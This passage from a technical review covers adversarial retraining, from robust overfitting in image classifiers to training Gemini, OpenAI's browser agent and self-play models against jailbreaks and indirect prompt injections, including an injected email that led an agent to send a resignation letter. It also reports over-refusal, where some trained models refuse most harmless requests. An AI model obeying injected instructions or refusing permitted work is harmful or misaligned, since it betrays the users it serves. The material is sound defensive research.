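The average changes slowly, with weights from 2,000 updates ago still counting 37% as much as the newest ones. Throughout the collapse, the averaged network kept 44% to 46% accuracy against PGD-10. Pan then measured the training loss and robustness along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The loss changed by at most 7.5%, while the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. He concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training does almost nothing to correct the drift.

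The 7.5% may understate the change. Pan trained with label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class to about 60% instead of 100%. A loss that includes this smoothing can't fall below about 1.5. At a loss of 2.0, training could therefore remove only about 0.5 more, and a 7.5% change would be 0.15, or about 30% of that.

Pan's remedy resets the weights to their average when validation accuracy against PGD-10 drops more than 8 points below its best value. Accuracy never dropped by more than 6.5 points in healthy runs, and it dropped by at least 9.6 in the first abnormal epoch of every collapse. In one run, a threshold of 8 led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%, while a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later and led to 7.94%. Resetting at a fixed epoch just before the known collapse gave 49.99%, so the benefit comes from the reset itself. With plain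 FGSM, the average eventually drifts too, and resetting to it gave only 38.34%.

The explanations are mostly compatible. Shortcuts and class patterns describe what a collapsed network has learned, while drift explains why training doesn't correct it. For example, a network could drift until it relies on a class pattern that a few large weights detect.

Lin and colleagues locate the damage in the early layers, whereas Pan found that eight large late layers accounted for 58% of the change in the weights, measured by squared size. Both could be true, because late layers contain most of ResNet-18's weights, and a small change in an early layer can affect everything after it. Lin and colleagues also trained with random starts at 16/255, while Pan used plain FGSM at 8/255. When Pan restored the most-changed fifth of the layers from a healthy checkpoint, PGD-10 accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%,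 compared with 40.9% before the collapse, which suggests the damage extends beyond a few weights. Restoring only the first five layers would test the early-layer account directly.

### Robust overfitting

A multi-step attack doesn't prevent robust overfitting. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) repeated Mądry and colleagues' PGD training on CIFAR-10 and tested the network throughout. Robust test accuracy reached 56.8% soon after the learning rate was first reduced, at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end, even though robust loss on the training images kept falling. In ordinary training, test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off, so developers had been used to training for as long as they could.

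They found the same pattern on four datasets:

| Dataset | Budget per pixel | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 points |

The best figures are slightly optimistic because they come from checkpoints selected on the test images. Changing the learning-rate schedule or the size of the network didn't prevent the decline. With smoother schedules, accuracy declined more smoothly, but its best value was lower.

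The finding changed how researchers interpreted earlier progress. TRADES had reported 56.6% robust accuracy, which seemed to be a large improvement over PGD training. Rice and colleagues matched it with ordinary PGD training by keeping the best checkpoint. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Comparing one retraining method's best checkpoint with another's last is therefore unfair.

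### Remedies for robust overfitting

Early stopping means measuring robust accuracy on separate validation images during training and keeping the best checkpoint. Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on the weights, several kinds of data augmentation, and adding unlabelled images. Only adding unlabelled images did better than early stopping alone. With the unlabelled images, results varied widely from epoch to epoch, but the best checkpoints were more robust than those from early stopping alone.

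Weight averaging can improve robustness further. The benchmark that Pan used already selects checkpoints by validation accuracy, and adding weight averaging to PGD training still raised AutoAttack accuracy from 44.33% to 50.49% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.44% to 26.90% on CIFAR-100. Averaging needs memory for a second copy of the weights but hardly any computation, so it is a sensible default.

Adversarial weight perturbation attacks the weights as well as the images. Lin and colleagues write its objective as

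$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\nu\in V}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta_i} L(w+\nu,\;x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i)$$

where w stands for the weights, ν for a small change to them and V for the set of changes allowed. At each update, training first attacks the images and then shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss on them. It computes the update at the shifted weights and removes the shift. This favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. A network that fits its training images only at one precise setting of the weights does badly under this test. Finding the weight shift takes extra computation, although Lin and colleagues' layer-aware version saves some by calculating both kinds of change together.

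More data makes it harder for a model to fit individual images. A run of 200 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images uses 10 million attacked images, and each original appears 200 times. Bartoldson and colleagues' 300 million synthetic images would fill such a run without repeats. A team should still check a sample of the synthetic labels before training.

Retraining in cycles may make robust overfitting worse. Rice and colleagues' networks overfitted even though a new perturbation was computed each time an image appeared. A stored example keeps the same perturbation, so the network has less variety to learn from. A team can reduce the repetition by attacking more originals in each cycle, making fewer passes through the pool, or computing new perturbations for stored originals.

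### Which examples cause it

Researchers have disagreed about whether high-loss or low-loss examples cause robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is severe at larger perturbation budgets and much milder at 2/255.

This fits the high-loss account somewhat better. A larger budget leaves fewer easy examples, so overfitting should become milder if they were the only cause. A larger budget also creates more images that no longer match their labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. But changing the budget also changes the attack and the loss surface, so the observation doesn't establish which account is right. A better test would continue training from the best checkpoint three times, once without the highest-loss tenth of the images, once without the lowest-loss tenth and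 once without a random tenth.

Recent work points to several causes of overfitting. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) names sharp loss landscapes and the memorisation of non-robust examples as key factors, and describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that robust learning can need far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple settings. Lin's thesis argues that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting all involve memorising particular training patterns too closely.

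*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes robust overfitting to the training objective. In the usual objective, the attacker and developer use the same loss, which only approximates classification errors. In the proposed alternative, the attacker directly maximises the margin by which a wrong class outscores the correct one, while the developer still minimises the ordinary loss. The work claims in one place that this eliminates robust overfitting and in another that it mitigates it, so it is safer to plan for mitigation only.

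### Diagnosing a failed cycle

To use the following table, a team needs four curves from every cycle: clean accuracy, accuracy against the training attack, accuracy against a longer PGD attack on training images, and accuracy against that longer attack on validation images. All attacks should use the same perturbation budget and run on the current weights.

| Curve seen | Likely failure | Confirming test | First remedy |
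|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises against the training attack but is always low against longer PGD | Attack-specific robustness | A different attack method at the same budget | Train with a multi-step attack or add a second attack |
| Accuracy against longer PGD drops by tens of points within an epoch, while FGSM accuracy stays high | Catastrophic overfitting | FGSM at several smaller budgets; accuracy that rises with the budget confirms it | Return to the last healthy checkpoint and train with multi-step PGD |
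| Robust accuracy keeps rising on training images and slowly falls on validation images | Robust overfitting | The same new attack on both sets for several saved checkpoints | Use the best checkpoint and average the weights |
| PGD accuracy is high, but AutoAttack accuracy is far lower | Gradient masking | PGD with rescaled class scores, and an attack that uses no gradients | Reject the checkpoint and change the loss or weighting |
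| Robust accuracy falls on both sets after the budget goes up | Budget too large for the current weights | Tests at the previous budget | Restore the earlier weights and use a smaller increase or a warm-up |

Pan defines catastrophic overfitting as a drop of more than 30 points in validation accuracy against PGD-10 in one epoch, after which that accuracy stays below 10% for the next three epochs while FGSM accuracy remains above 30%. The rule is useful for counting collapses afterwards, but a team that waits three epochs before acting will lose time. A drop of 8 points is a better alarm if healthy runs in the same setup vary by less than that.

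In a retraining cycle with FGSM, a collapse can be mistaken for robustness because the next attack fails on nearly every input and adds almost no adversarial examples to the pool. If the training attack's success rate drops suddenly, the team should test the model against an attack with more steps before deciding that it has become robust.

### Choosing the checkpoint for the next cycle

The next cycle should start from the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on validation images, provided that a stronger attack confirms the result. The last checkpoint is often worse, and starting from it can make a drop in robust accuracy look like a gain. For example, the final weights of Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 48.6% robust accuracy, while an earlier checkpoint had 53.4%. If a new cycle started from the final weights and reached 52%, it would appear to gain 3.4 points but would still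 be 1.4 points below the earlier checkpoint.

The team should save checkpoints often after each reduction of the learning rate, because the best accuracy may last only briefly. The validation images must come from originals that have no attacked versions in the pool. The team should also not use the final test images to choose a checkpoint, or the reported accuracy will be too high.

The averaged weights are a separate candidate. Batch normalisation rescales activations using stored statistics, which need to be recomputed for the averaged weights. Pan recomputed them on 4,096 training images, and without this step the averaged network did no better than chance. His resets show that training can continue successfully from averaged weights.

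The choice could look like this, with made-up results:

| Checkpoint | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 12 | 81% | 51% | 47% |
| Epoch 12, averaged weights | 81% | 53% | 49% |
| Epoch 17 | 92% | 54% | 8% |
| Epoch 20, the last | 84% | 47% | 43% |

Based on PGD-20 accuracy alone, epoch 17 would be the best checkpoint, but its accuracy drops sharply under AutoAttack. The sudden 11-point rise in clean accuracy was another sign of overfitting to the training attack. The averaged weights from epoch 12 are the best starting point for the next cycle.

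Pan found a similar case in his runs. One collapsed checkpoint had 43.2% validation accuracy against PGD-10 but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. Another run had 59.2% against PGD-10 on the validation images but 25.6% against 50-step PGD on the test images. He attributes this gap to the model memorising the validation distribution. A team that sees such a large gap should also check whether validation images have entered the training set. To save compute, it can run AutoAttack on only the two or three checkpoints that do best under PGD.

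The chosen checkpoint should also produce the next set of adversarial examples. If a collapsed checkpoint has already added FGSM images to the pool, the team should remove them and attack the original images again, because many of the FGSM images may have a lower loss than the originals.

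## Retraining language models and agents on new attacks

The text-classifier loop limited the attacker to ten added tokens. Most attacks on deployed language models have no such limit, and people or other language models write them in ordinary language. In a jailbreak, a user words a harmful request so that the model answers it instead of refusing. Indirect prompt injections target agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a browser. The attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads while working for someone else. For example, a user may ask the agent to summarise an email that contains an instruction to forward private data to the attacker.

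### What changes when attacks are free text

Free text has no agreed measure of distance that could serve as a perturbation budget. Instead, the threat model defines where the attacker may write, such as one email in an inbox, and what counts as success. Letting the attacker write in more places is like increasing the budget, while allowing more attempts makes the attack stronger.

Without a budget, an attacker can change a request so much that the correct response changes too. If an attacker rewrites a request for malware until it only asks how antivirus software works, the model should answer it, and the attack has found no error. Evaluating an attack therefore requires judging whether the rewritten request still calls for a refusal, and then whether the response was harmful. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and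 colleagues, 2025) uses a language-model classifier for both judgements. For agents, a program can often check the outcome. In *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a program inspects the agent's actions, or the state they leave behind, and records separately whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent finished the user's task. A judge's errors distort the measured success rate and, if training uses its verdicts as rewards, also distort what the model learns.

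Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is the counterpart of lost clean accuracy. A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, only 2.36% of adaptive injections succeeded against one model trained to resist jailbreaks, but the model completed only 7.64% of tasks when it was not under attack. Although this isn't a fair test of the method, because the model was trained for conversation and not tool use, it shows why a low attack success rate means little by itself.

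Liu and colleagues build a penalty for over-refusal into the reward. The model gains one reward if its response is harmless and loses the same amount if it is harmful. It gains another for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses it for the opposite choice. If each reward is worth 1 point, three simple policies earn the following:

| Policy | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt | Average, 50% harmless prompts | Average, 10% harmless prompts |
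|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Answer everything | −2 | 2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Refuse only harmful prompts | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If only 10% of the prompts are harmless, a model that refuses everything gets almost as much reward as one that tells harmful and harmless prompts apart. Liu and colleagues use an equal mix, and so does *MAGIC* (2026), another method that trains an attacker and a defender together. The harmless prompts also need to look suspicious, or the model can learn to refuse anything that resembles an attack. Liu and colleagues' attacker therefore rewrites harmless prompts too, and gets a reward if the defender refuses them.

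### Rounds with human attackers

Early retraining loops for text relied on people to write the attacks. Adversarial NLI (2019) collected examples over three rounds in which people tried to fool a model at natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied longer sequences of such rounds. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) that in most of this early work people could easily find adversarial examples unaided because the tasks were hard for the models. They chose an easier task, on which attacks became hard to find after the first retraining.

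Their classifier reads a short story excerpt and a proposed next sentence, and decides whether that sentence introduces an injury. The researchers first trained it on 166,210 labelled snippets. In each of three rounds, they then collected attacks on the current classifier, had contractors label them, and trained a new classifier on all the data so far.

| Round | Who wrote the attacks | New training examples | Labelled injurious |
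|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractors without help | 1,492 | 46% |
| 2 | GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, paraphrasing round 1 | 12,514 | 21% |
| 3 | Contractors with a rewriting tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. Contractors could submit a snippet only if it scored below 0.05 and they believed it described an injury.

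The last column shows how often free-text attacks change the correct answer. Labellers called fewer than half of the first-round snippets injurious, and only about a fifth of the paraphrases. The researchers had kept only paraphrases that the classifier accepted as safe, and in many cases the classifier was right. If they had copied the label "injurious" from the originals, they would have trained on thousands of wrong labels. The paraphrases also add less variety than their number suggests, because the researchers generated five to ten for each original.

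To test the result, contractors attacked the classifiers again without knowing which one they faced. With the tool, a successful attack took 13 minutes on average against the original classifier and 26 against the final one. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 to 44 minutes, but the uncertainty is large, and attacks on the final classifier may have taken anywhere from 1.5 to 3.5 times as long. The contractors could adapt their attacks to the retrained classifier because they could see its scores.

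Accuracy on ordinary snippets did not fall. The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injurious snippets and rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. That rejection rate would be high for a chatbot, but this classifier filters a story generator, which can write another sentence. Human raters found the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones.

Ziegler and colleagues also tested each classifier on the attacks written against the others. The final classifier resisted attacks written against earlier versions, while attacks written against the final classifier worked nearly as well on those versions. Retraining had therefore removed some weaknesses without creating many new ones, unlike in the linear game, where each update reversed the last.

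The attacks remained limited in variety. Partway through the first and third rounds, the researchers switched the target to a partly retrained classifier. In the first round, they did this to try to get more varied examples. Contractors still tended to write borderline cases. When the researchers used the tool themselves with different tactics, they found more blatant failures, and they concluded that training needs a more diverse pool of stronger attacks. The doubled attack time therefore reflects how hard the task was for these contractors, and a different group could do much better.

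They also tried to train a language model to write the attacks, but failed. By 2025, developers had trained models that could do this, and automated attackers now supply most of the examples in published retraining loops.

### Retraining Gemini on prompt injections

Google DeepMind used automated attacks to train Gemini 2.5, its 2025 model, to ignore indirect prompt injections. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how they made the training data:

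1. Write varied conversations that involve different tools, histories and kinds of private information.
2. Run three automated attacks on them, use the results to generate many thousands of further injections, and keep those that work.
3. Run each successful attack again with a warning in the prompt, and keep the responses that complete the user's request and ignore the injection.
4. Fine-tune the model on the attacked conversations paired with these responses, and combine this with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes instead of supplying a model answer.

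In step 3, the model writes its own corrections, so they stay close to its usual style and fine-tuning is less likely to damage its other abilities. A refusal would be the wrong correction, because the user still wants the email summarised.

The researchers tested whether an attacker could steal a passport number through an email function, which appeared in the training data, and a calendar function, which did not. TAP and Actor Critic generate injections in natural language, while Beam Search generates strings of random tokens. The table gives each attack's success rate when it searches for new injections against the model being tested.

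| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the average of the six drops in percentage points. The drops varied widely between attacks. Training nearly stopped the attacks that used random strings, but TAP still succeeded almost every time through the calendar, after 2,160 queries to the model.

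The model looked much more robust when tested on old attacks. On 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had run only this test. Mądry and colleagues' image network showed the same gap between old and fresh examples.

Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in many ways besides the adversarial data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that data. Shi and colleagues suspect that the newer model's greater ability partly offset the benefit of the training, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow injected ones better. The calendar results show some transfer to a new tool, but they do not measure transfer to new kinds of attack, because training and testing used the same three attack methods.

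The retrained model showed no noticeable loss of general ability. It scored level with other leading models on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbot answers, but that score does not directly measure over-refusal in agents.

In the calendar test, adding the warning to the prompt at test time protected against TAP far more than training did. With the warning, TAP succeeded on 10.8% of attempts against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against the retrained Gemini 2.5. But the warning tells the model not to reveal private information, so it can also stop the model from sharing information the user wants shared. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend adversarial training as one layer of defence among several.

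### OpenAI's browser agent and GPT-Red

OpenAI trains the attacker as well as the agent. Its loop for the agent in the ChatGPT Atlas browser, described in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), works as follows:

1. An attacker model proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions.
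3. The attacker revises the injection and tries again several times before it submits a final version. Reinforcement learning then rewards successful attacks.
4. When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent, giving priority to attacks on which the current agent fails.
5. OpenAI releases the updated agent and uses the recorded attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards.

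In one attack found this way, a malicious email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The agent sent it, though the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI's attacker can see the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't, and OpenAI hopes this will help it find attacks before they do. The company also reports that the attacker found strategies its human testers had missed.

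The loop adapts to each new agent by design, but OpenAI gives no success rates from before and after retraining, so its account doesn't show how much robustness a cycle adds. The account is still good evidence that a developer can run such a loop on a released product. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a more general attacker. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), earlier ways of searching for attacks did not scale, and the company's latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests. OpenAI trained GPT-Red together with a varied set of defender models. According to Appen's *GPT-Red* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI training data, GPT-Red is rewarded for causing a specified failure, and the defenders are rewarded for resisting while still completing the original task.

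OpenAI then used GPT-Red in training its production models. The Hacker News (2026) reports the company's claim that, on a benchmark of direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as GPT-5.5, which was released four months earlier. Other differences between the two models could account for part of the improvement. A stronger test would be to train GPT-Red further against the finished GPT-5.6 Sol and measure how often its attacks then succeed.

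### Training the attacker and defender together

In self-play, the attacker and defender learn at the same time, so the attacks change as the defence improves. Liu and colleagues use one language model for both roles. It rewrites a seed prompt as an attack, responds to that attack as the defender, and learns from the rewards for both roles. In either role, the model can reason privately before it writes anything the other role can see.

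They justify this with a short proof. Suppose a reward model gives unsafe responses a negative score and a plain refusal a score of zero. The defender can always get zero by refusing, so its average score at an equilibrium of the game is at least zero. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would switch to it and bring the average below zero. At equilibrium, then, no prompt leads to a response that the reward model would score as unsafe. The guarantee depends on how accurately the reward model scores safety, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

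Self-play reduced successful attacks but fell far short of stopping them. The researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with attacks that adjust to the model's responses. On the 14-billion-parameter model, an attack that repeatedly refines one prompt succeeded 10.8% of the time after training, down from 21.8%. A multi-turn attack succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. Self-play had used only single prompts, which may explain the smaller gain against the multi-turn attack.

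Self-play also defended better against attacks than training on a fixed set of them. When both methods included the same extra training on ordinary conversations, attacks from one set of adversarial prompts succeeded 37.2% of the time against the self-play model and 50.5% of the time against the model trained on fixed attacks. The self-play model answered slightly fewer of the harmless prompts that resembled attacks (96.9%, compared with 98.8%).

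*MAGIC* comes closer to retraining in cycles. It trains the defender against a fixed attacker, then updates the attacker against the new defender, and repeats.

Zhang and colleagues apply joint training to nine-billion-parameter agents. The defender earns 1 point for completing the task safely, loses 0.2 for failing the task without being compromised, and loses 1 whenever the attack succeeds. The attacker and defender each play against current and past opponents. In a final stage, the trained attackers attack two stronger language models, and the defender learns from the runs in which one of these teacher models completed the task safely. The table shows the effect of each part of the training.

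| Training | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed safely under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.10% | 41.31% | 77.92% | 39.60% |
| Fixed attacks only | 4.96% | 31.03% | 75.58% | 46.70% |
| Joint training, current opponents | 4.56% | 28.14% | 80.04% | 52.93% |
| Joint training, current and past opponents | 4.37% | 25.78% | 79.19% | 54.84% |
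| The same, then teacher demonstrations | 0.40% | 0.22% | 80.47% | 76.24% |

The three methods without demonstrations perform almost equally well against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks still succeed at least a quarter of the time against all of them. Most of the improvement comes from the demonstrations. In a separate comparison, demonstrations alone reduced adaptive attack success to 15.00% when the teachers had faced fixed attacks and to 5.98% when they had faced the trained attackers. Joint training followed by training on the second set of demonstrations reduced it to 0.25%. Joint training therefore helped in two ways, by improving the defender and by producing attackers that elicited better demonstrations. Adaptive attacks succeeded against one of the teachers only 0.42% of the time, so the defender was partly copying a model that was already robust.

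In these tests, the attacker's weights stayed fixed, although it could revise its injections during a task. Zhang and colleagues then trained an attacker further against the finished defender, and its success rate peaked at 0.59%. With eight attempts per case, spread over four stored attackers, at least one attempt succeeded in 4.97% of cases.

A different attacker succeeded much more often. On an outside benchmark where GPT-5.4 wrote the adaptive attacks, 37.4% succeeded against the untrained agent, 15.8% after joint training and 14.1% after the demonstrations. The benchmark also uses different tasks, so the gap may not be due entirely to the attacker. But Zhang and colleagues started their attacker from the same base model as the defender, and they warn that other attackers could expose weaknesses it misses.

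*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, June 2026), a smaller experiment, retrained an eight-billion-parameter agent during use on a pool of its own recent conversations. In 100 scenarios, another model tried to talk the agent into breaking its rules, adapting as the agent improved. The share of scenarios in which the agent kept to its rules rose from 27.2% to 75.2%, though the final test included scenarios from training. On groups of scenarios it had not yet reached, the agent kept to its rules 61.2% of the time, averaged over successive checkpoints. By the end, its success rate on earlier groups was 4.2 points below its best on those groups, so it forgot little.

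With one training algorithm, keeping each stored conversation for up to 25 updates worked better than discarding it sooner, but keeping it for 50 made training unstable. The best algorithm remained stable at 50. A team that retrains from a pool of conversations should therefore tune the age limit for its own algorithm.

### When the attacker repeats one pattern

An attacker rewarded only for success has no incentive to find a second method once one works. Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, and a classifier that distinguished 35 tactics assigned 86.3% of the attacks to one of them. The attacker turned prompts on many subjects into requests about disinformation campaigns.

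In a retraining cycle, this collapse fills the pool with variants of one attack. The next model learns to resist them, so the attack success rate drops sharply, although the model may be no safer against other attacks. It may also learn to refuse harmless questions about the subject of those attacks.

A novelty reward makes repetition less profitable. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an attacker that sees its past attempts and earns rewards for attacks that both succeed and differ from them. A simple rule of this kind, for illustration, would be

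$$R = s\,(1-m)$$

where s is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure, and m is the similarity to the closest earlier attack, from 0 to 1. An old pattern that works 90% of the time with a similarity of 0.95 earns 0.045 on average. A new one that works only 20% of the time, with a similarity of 0.3, earns 0.14. Multiplying the two terms also prevents the attacker from earning rewards for strange text that never works.

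The similarity measure should compare tactics as well as wording or subject. Otherwise, an attack that applies the same trick to a new subject can still count as novel. The 2024 method therefore uses a measure based on the style of the attack.

Quotas guarantee coverage more directly. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) describes training over six categories of attack, including direct and indirect prompt injection, misleading information and malicious tool descriptions. A team could reserve a share of each cycle's examples for every category. But quotas by subject don't ensure varied tactics. Liu and colleagues' attacker, for example, collapsed despite starting from many different prompts.

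Changing the opponent also helps. In Liu and colleagues' self-play runs, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, because the defender learned to resist whichever one became common. Zhang and colleagues compared runs with and without past opponents before the demonstration stage. Storing both past attackers and past defenders raised safe task completion under adaptive attack from 51.73% to 54.09%, while storing only one side raised it by less than a percentage point. These small differences may be noise, since each comes from a single run. The resulting attackers differed more, succeeding against the untrained agent 65.65% of the time when both sides had faced past opponents, 63.10% when only the attacker had, and 58.20% when only the defender had.

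The attacker's reward also has to specify the right kind of failure. In *AgentSafeEvo*, the attacker writes the user's request and the tool definitions, and its reward is the negative of the defender's average reward, which covers both safety and usefulness. The attacker could therefore raise its reward by writing tasks that nobody can complete. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by rewarding the attacker only for verified attacks, apart from a small reward for correctly formatted attempts.

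### Perturbing the model's internal states

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and transforms these numbers through many layers. An attacker with access to the model can change the numbers directly by arbitrarily small amounts, so a perturbation budget can again limit the size of the change. The training objective is the same as for images, except that the attacker changes these numbers instead of pixels, by at most ε, and the correct answer is the response the model should give, such as a refusal. PGD can also search for the worst change in small steps, as it does for images.

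Shi and colleagues describe two such methods from 2024. Xhonneux and colleagues perturb the embeddings and add a second loss on ordinary data to keep the model useful. They found that the resulting robustness can carry over to real-text attacks. Casper and colleagues' latent adversarial training perturbs the hidden layers instead. It is meant to protect against failures the developer has no examples of, since it doesn't need a working attack to start from.

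The main advantage of perturbing the internal space is speed. Each gradient step can improve the perturbation directly, whereas a text search has to try many discrete tokens. Liu and colleagues note that some earlier text-search methods took hours per attack. If ε is small, the developer also doesn't need a person or another model to check that rewritten text has kept its meaning.

However, the budget is harder to interpret than 8/255. Suppose a token has the embedding (1, 0) and its nearest neighbour is at (0.6, 0.8), a distance of about 0.89. At ε = 0.1, the attack can reach (1, 0.1), which corresponds to no token, but it can't reach the neighbour, which an attacker could type. Training may therefore cover states that no text produces while missing some that real text does. The effect of a given ε also varies by layer, because a layer whose values are ten times as large as another's needs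 ten times the budget for the same relative change.

Over-refusal can be severe. When Liu and colleagues applied latent adversarial training to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, it almost eliminated harmful responses, but the share of harmless test prompts the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. On a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the share fell from 94.8% to 55.2%. Self-play, the researchers' own method, kept it near 95% on both models. They were testing latent adversarial training as a rival method, and other settings might have done better, but the size of the drop shows that a team needs to test harmless requests throughout this kind of training.

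Training on text that an attacker has found takes more computation per example than training on internal perturbations, but every example is something an outsider could send. Internal perturbations need little enough computation to use at every update. To compare the two, a team could train a model with each, using the same amount of computation and the same share of harmless prompts, then run a new text attack against both models. It should compare attack success rates at similar rates of over-refusal, because a model can always lower its attack success rate by refusing more prompts, including harmless ones.

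## Testing each cycle and deciding whether to run another

A retrained model usually resists the attacks it trained on, so a team also has to test it with attacks that played no part in training. After each cycle, it can run six tests on inputs kept out of the example pool:

| Test | How to run it | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Use the same unaltered inputs every time | The model does worse on ordinary inputs |
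| Training attack | Use the training settings on the new weights | The training itself failed |
| Stronger training attack | Keep the budget and add steps and restarts | The model resists only a short search |
| Earlier attacks | Use their original settings on the new weights | The model has forgotten earlier training |
| Held-out attacks | Keep the settings fixed and never train on the results | The robustness is specific to the training attacks |
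| Adapted attack | Redesign, retune or retrain the attack for the new model | An attacker who studies the model can still break it |

Every test except the adapted attack should use the same inputs, budget, number of steps and restarts, and random seeds in each cycle. If the team improves an attack between cycles 4 and 5, it should also run the new version on the saved model from cycle 4. Every attack has to search again on the new weights instead of reusing stored examples.

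The adapted attack changes with every model, so its results can't be compared fairly across cycles and belong in a separate column. They matter most for judging a single model, where the lowest robust accuracy measured under any attack at a given budget is the closest estimate of its true robust accuracy.

A held-out attack loses its value as an independent test once the team trains on it or uses it to pick checkpoints. It then belongs with the earlier attacks, and the team needs a replacement that searches differently. For a model trained with PGD, an attack that doesn't use gradients is a better choice than another version of PGD.

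### AutoAttack and hidden gradients

For image classifiers, AutoAttack is the usual fixed test. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks with preset settings, so that nobody has to tune them for each new model:

1. AutoPGD (APGD) takes 100 steps with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.
2. APGD with a different loss, described below, aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
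3. FAB looks for the smallest change that turns the image into each of nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack changes randomly placed square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four.

At a budget of 8/255, APGD starts with steps of 16/255, large enough to cross the whole allowed range. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size and continues from the best point so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. For example, if only 15 of the first 22 steps raise the loss, the step size drops to 8/255.

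The second loss protects against hidden gradients. Suppose a network gives three classes scores of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the network's answers, but the probability of the wrong classes falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use can't represent a value that small, so the computed gradient of the cross-entropy loss is exactly zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, and the image is counted as robust even though an adversarial example may be close by.

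Croce and Hein replace cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Its basic form is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{k\neq y}z_k}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where z_y is the correct class's score and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and multiplying the scores by 100 leaves it at −0.5. It becomes positive when the model misclassifies the image. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at a chosen wrong class.

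For one published CIFAR-10 defence, the cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel, so PGD was ineffective until Croce and Hein divided the network's scores by a constant. Multiplying the scores had exposed the weakness in GAIRAT, so a team that rescales scores as a test should try both multiplying and dividing.

Changing the attack's loss lowered robust accuracy more than improving its steps did. On 43 networks, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR. APGD lowered these averages to 54.00% and 48.53%.

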